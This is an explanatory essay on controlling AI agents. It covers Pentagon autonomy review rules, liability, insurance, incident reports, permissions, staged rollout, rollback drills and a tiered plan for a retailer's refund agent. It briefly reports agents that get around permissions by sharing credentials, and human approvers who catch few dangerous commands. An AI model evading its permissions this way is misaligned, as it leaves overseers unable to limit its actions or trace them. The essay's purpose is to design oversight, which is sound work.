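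The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets up an independent authority of this sort for weapons. Unless a weapon is exempt, three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces use it. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy that adapts, and that it will stop or ask for instructions if it cannot stay within its limits. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings requires both approvals again. A company could apply a similar rule to AI agents, since replacing an agent's model can make earlier tests much less informative.

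The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from senior review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden attacks. This exemption may be necessary for defence, but it relies on a supervisor who may have only seconds to judge what the automation is doing, and automation bias is a particular concern under those conditions. The directive also does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities.

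Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not explain what "appropriate levels" of human judgment are or who decides. It also reports that officials can waive the senior review, and that by 2019 no weapon had been required to go through it. The review therefore had no record of stopping a bad weapon, though this could be because it had deterred risky projects or because the military had built only exempt weapons.

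An oversight body also needs staff. The Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Like an overloaded reviewer, an understaffed team at the retailer would have to either delay releases or approve them unread.

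The 2023 version of the directive was still current in July 2026, with an update pending. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need updating because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. This disagreement matters because a weapon's category determines whether it needs senior review. In June 2026, a Senate committee endorsed a defence bill that would write the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would make the requirement harder for a later administration to drop, but would not clarify what it means.

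### Liability, insurance and incident reports

None of these measures changes what the retailer gains by skipping a check. In the earlier example, a $5 check had a 0.5% chance of preventing an error that cost the retailer $600 and its customers $1,400. A law that made the retailer compensate customers in full would raise the value of the check to the retailer from $3 to $10, but only if every customer claimed.

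Suppose a quarter of them notice the error and claim. The retailer then expects to pay $950 per error, so the check is worth $4.75, which is still less than it costs. If courts awarded double compensation, the expected cost would rise to $1,300 per error and the check would be worth $6.50. Liability therefore works best for harm that people can see and trace. Where they cannot, it needs to be supplemented with penalties or regular inspections. Liability also does little to deter a company that could not afford to pay for the harm it might cause.

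Insurance can turn the risk of a future claim into a premium that the company pays now. An insurer might offer the retailer a lower premium if an independent team audits its agent's refunds. American insurers set a precedent in the 1860s, when they began both insuring and inspecting steam boilers. But boiler explosions are mostly separate events, while a fault in a widely used AI model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. An insurer might exclude such losses, leaving the company or its customers to bear them. Insurance also becomes a formality if the insurer accepts a completed questionnaire as proof of good checks.

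Incident reporting helps with failures too rare for one company to learn from. If an agent makes a disastrous change once in 100,000, a retailer that releases 10,000 changes a year will see one about every ten years. A hundred such retailers would see about ten a year. Reporting takes staff time and can damage an honest company's reputation, so companies may define "incident" narrowly. American aviation reduces this problem with a confidential scheme that NASA runs on behalf of the regulator, which generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations.

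The Senate bill would require the Defense Department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety tests, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Reports to an outside body are harder to suppress than internal ones, but officials can still mislead an outside investigator, as happened with Robodebt.

### Permissions, staged rollout and rollback

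A company that justifies giving an agent autonomy because the possible losses are small has to keep them small. The most dependable way is to withhold permissions, because an agent that cannot reach the payment database cannot erase it, however badly it behaves. The drawback is that people must do the work that requires those permissions.

Permissions do little to limit agents that can get around them by sharing credentials, the passwords or keys that identify them to other systems. A VentureBeat article that Plumb links to reports that 22 of 37 companies that enforced permissions for AI agents still had agents sharing credentials. If the retailer's website agent and refund agent use the same key, the website agent may be able to issue refunds, and the logs may not show which agent issued them.

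Staged rollout limits how many people a fault can reach before someone notices. Suppose a new version of the refund agent gets 1 in 500 refunds wrong. If it handles 50,000 a day, it makes about 100 errors on the first day. If the retailer starts with 1% of refunds, the agent makes about one error a day, and there is a 95% chance of at least one within three days. If monitoring detects only half the errors, it takes six days to have a 95% chance of detecting one.

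CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed machines immediately, so releasing it first to 1% of the affected computers would have revealed the problem after crashing about 80,000 of them instead of more than 8 million. Staged release helps much less with a tax error that appears at the end of the year. It is also a formality if each stage ends automatically after an hour, whether or not faults have had time to appear. For an urgent security fix, the delay may do more harm than a fault would.

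Staff need to practise rollback. Once a month, the retailer could release a harmless change at a random hour and time how long the staff on duty take to notice it and restore the old version. A drill takes a few hours and would test the monitoring as well as the undo function. If staff knew about the drill in advance, it would measure only how fast they work when they are ready.

Companies do not seem to have settled on one remedy. In August, VentureBeat asked respondents which reliability investment would grow most over the next year. Plumb reports that 30% chose human review, 26% chose monitoring of live systems and 21% chose automated evaluation. The difference between the first two could be due to chance.

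### From suggesting refunds to issuing them alone

These remedies can work together if an agent earns autonomy in steps and can lose it again. Suppose the retailer receives 1,500 refund requests each working day in one country, and wants an agent to settle the 1,200 that are for less than $50 on its own. The payment software already blocks any refund larger than the original payment, so the retailer will accept a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 refunds.

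| What the agent may do | Evidence needed before this step | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a decision to staff | It passes tests covering every kind of refund, and it has no access to payments | Staff make more errors with its suggestions than without them, so the retailer withdraws it |
| Issue a refund once a person approves | No serious error in 300 blind comparisons; approvers catch at least 40 of 50 planted errors | Approvers catch fewer than 40 in a monthly repeat, so it returns to suggesting |
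| Issue refunds under $50 alone | No serious error in 3,000 blind comparisons; staff pass an unannounced rollback drill; no fault appears in a staged rollout | Four or more serious errors in a weekly audit of 1,000 refunds, a failed drill or a new underlying model, so it returns to approval |

In a blind comparison, a member of staff decides each request before seeing the agent's answer, and a senior colleague settles any disagreement. If staff saw the answer first, their agreement might only show that they had deferred to it. Staff could make 300 blind decisions a day while the agent's actions still need approval, so 3,000 would take two weeks. The senior colleague should also recheck some cases where the staff member and the agent agreed, in case both were wrong.

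The planted errors test whether approval works as a safeguard. If approvers caught only 7 of 50, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands, the agent would be acting almost alone at the second step. The retailer should then require the third step's evidence before letting the agent issue any refunds.

An agent that makes serious errors in exactly 1 refund in 1,000 would reach the audit limit of four in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. An agent with five times that error rate would have a 74% chance of reaching it in any week and a 93% chance within two weeks. A lower limit would catch bad agents sooner but interrupt acceptable ones more often.

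At five minutes and $5 per refund, the audit costs $5,000 a week, compared with $30,000 for staff to settle all 6,000 small refunds. The release team, not the product team, should choose the sample and have authority to change the limit. Otherwise, managers who find five errors one week may raise the limit to six.

The agent is sent back whenever its underlying model is replaced, even if nothing has gone wrong, much as the Pentagon's directive requires new approval for a substantially changed weapon. The retailer can shorten the interruption by running the new model on copies of current requests while the old one continues to issue refunds. The new model can take over once it has completed 3,000 clean comparisons and a staged rollout.

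Returning to human approval also requires staff. Reviewing 6,000 refunds a week at five minutes each takes 500 hours, or about 13 full-time employees. If the retailer has dismissed them to save money and an audit then finds four errors, the retailer will have to either stop refunds or let the agent continue.
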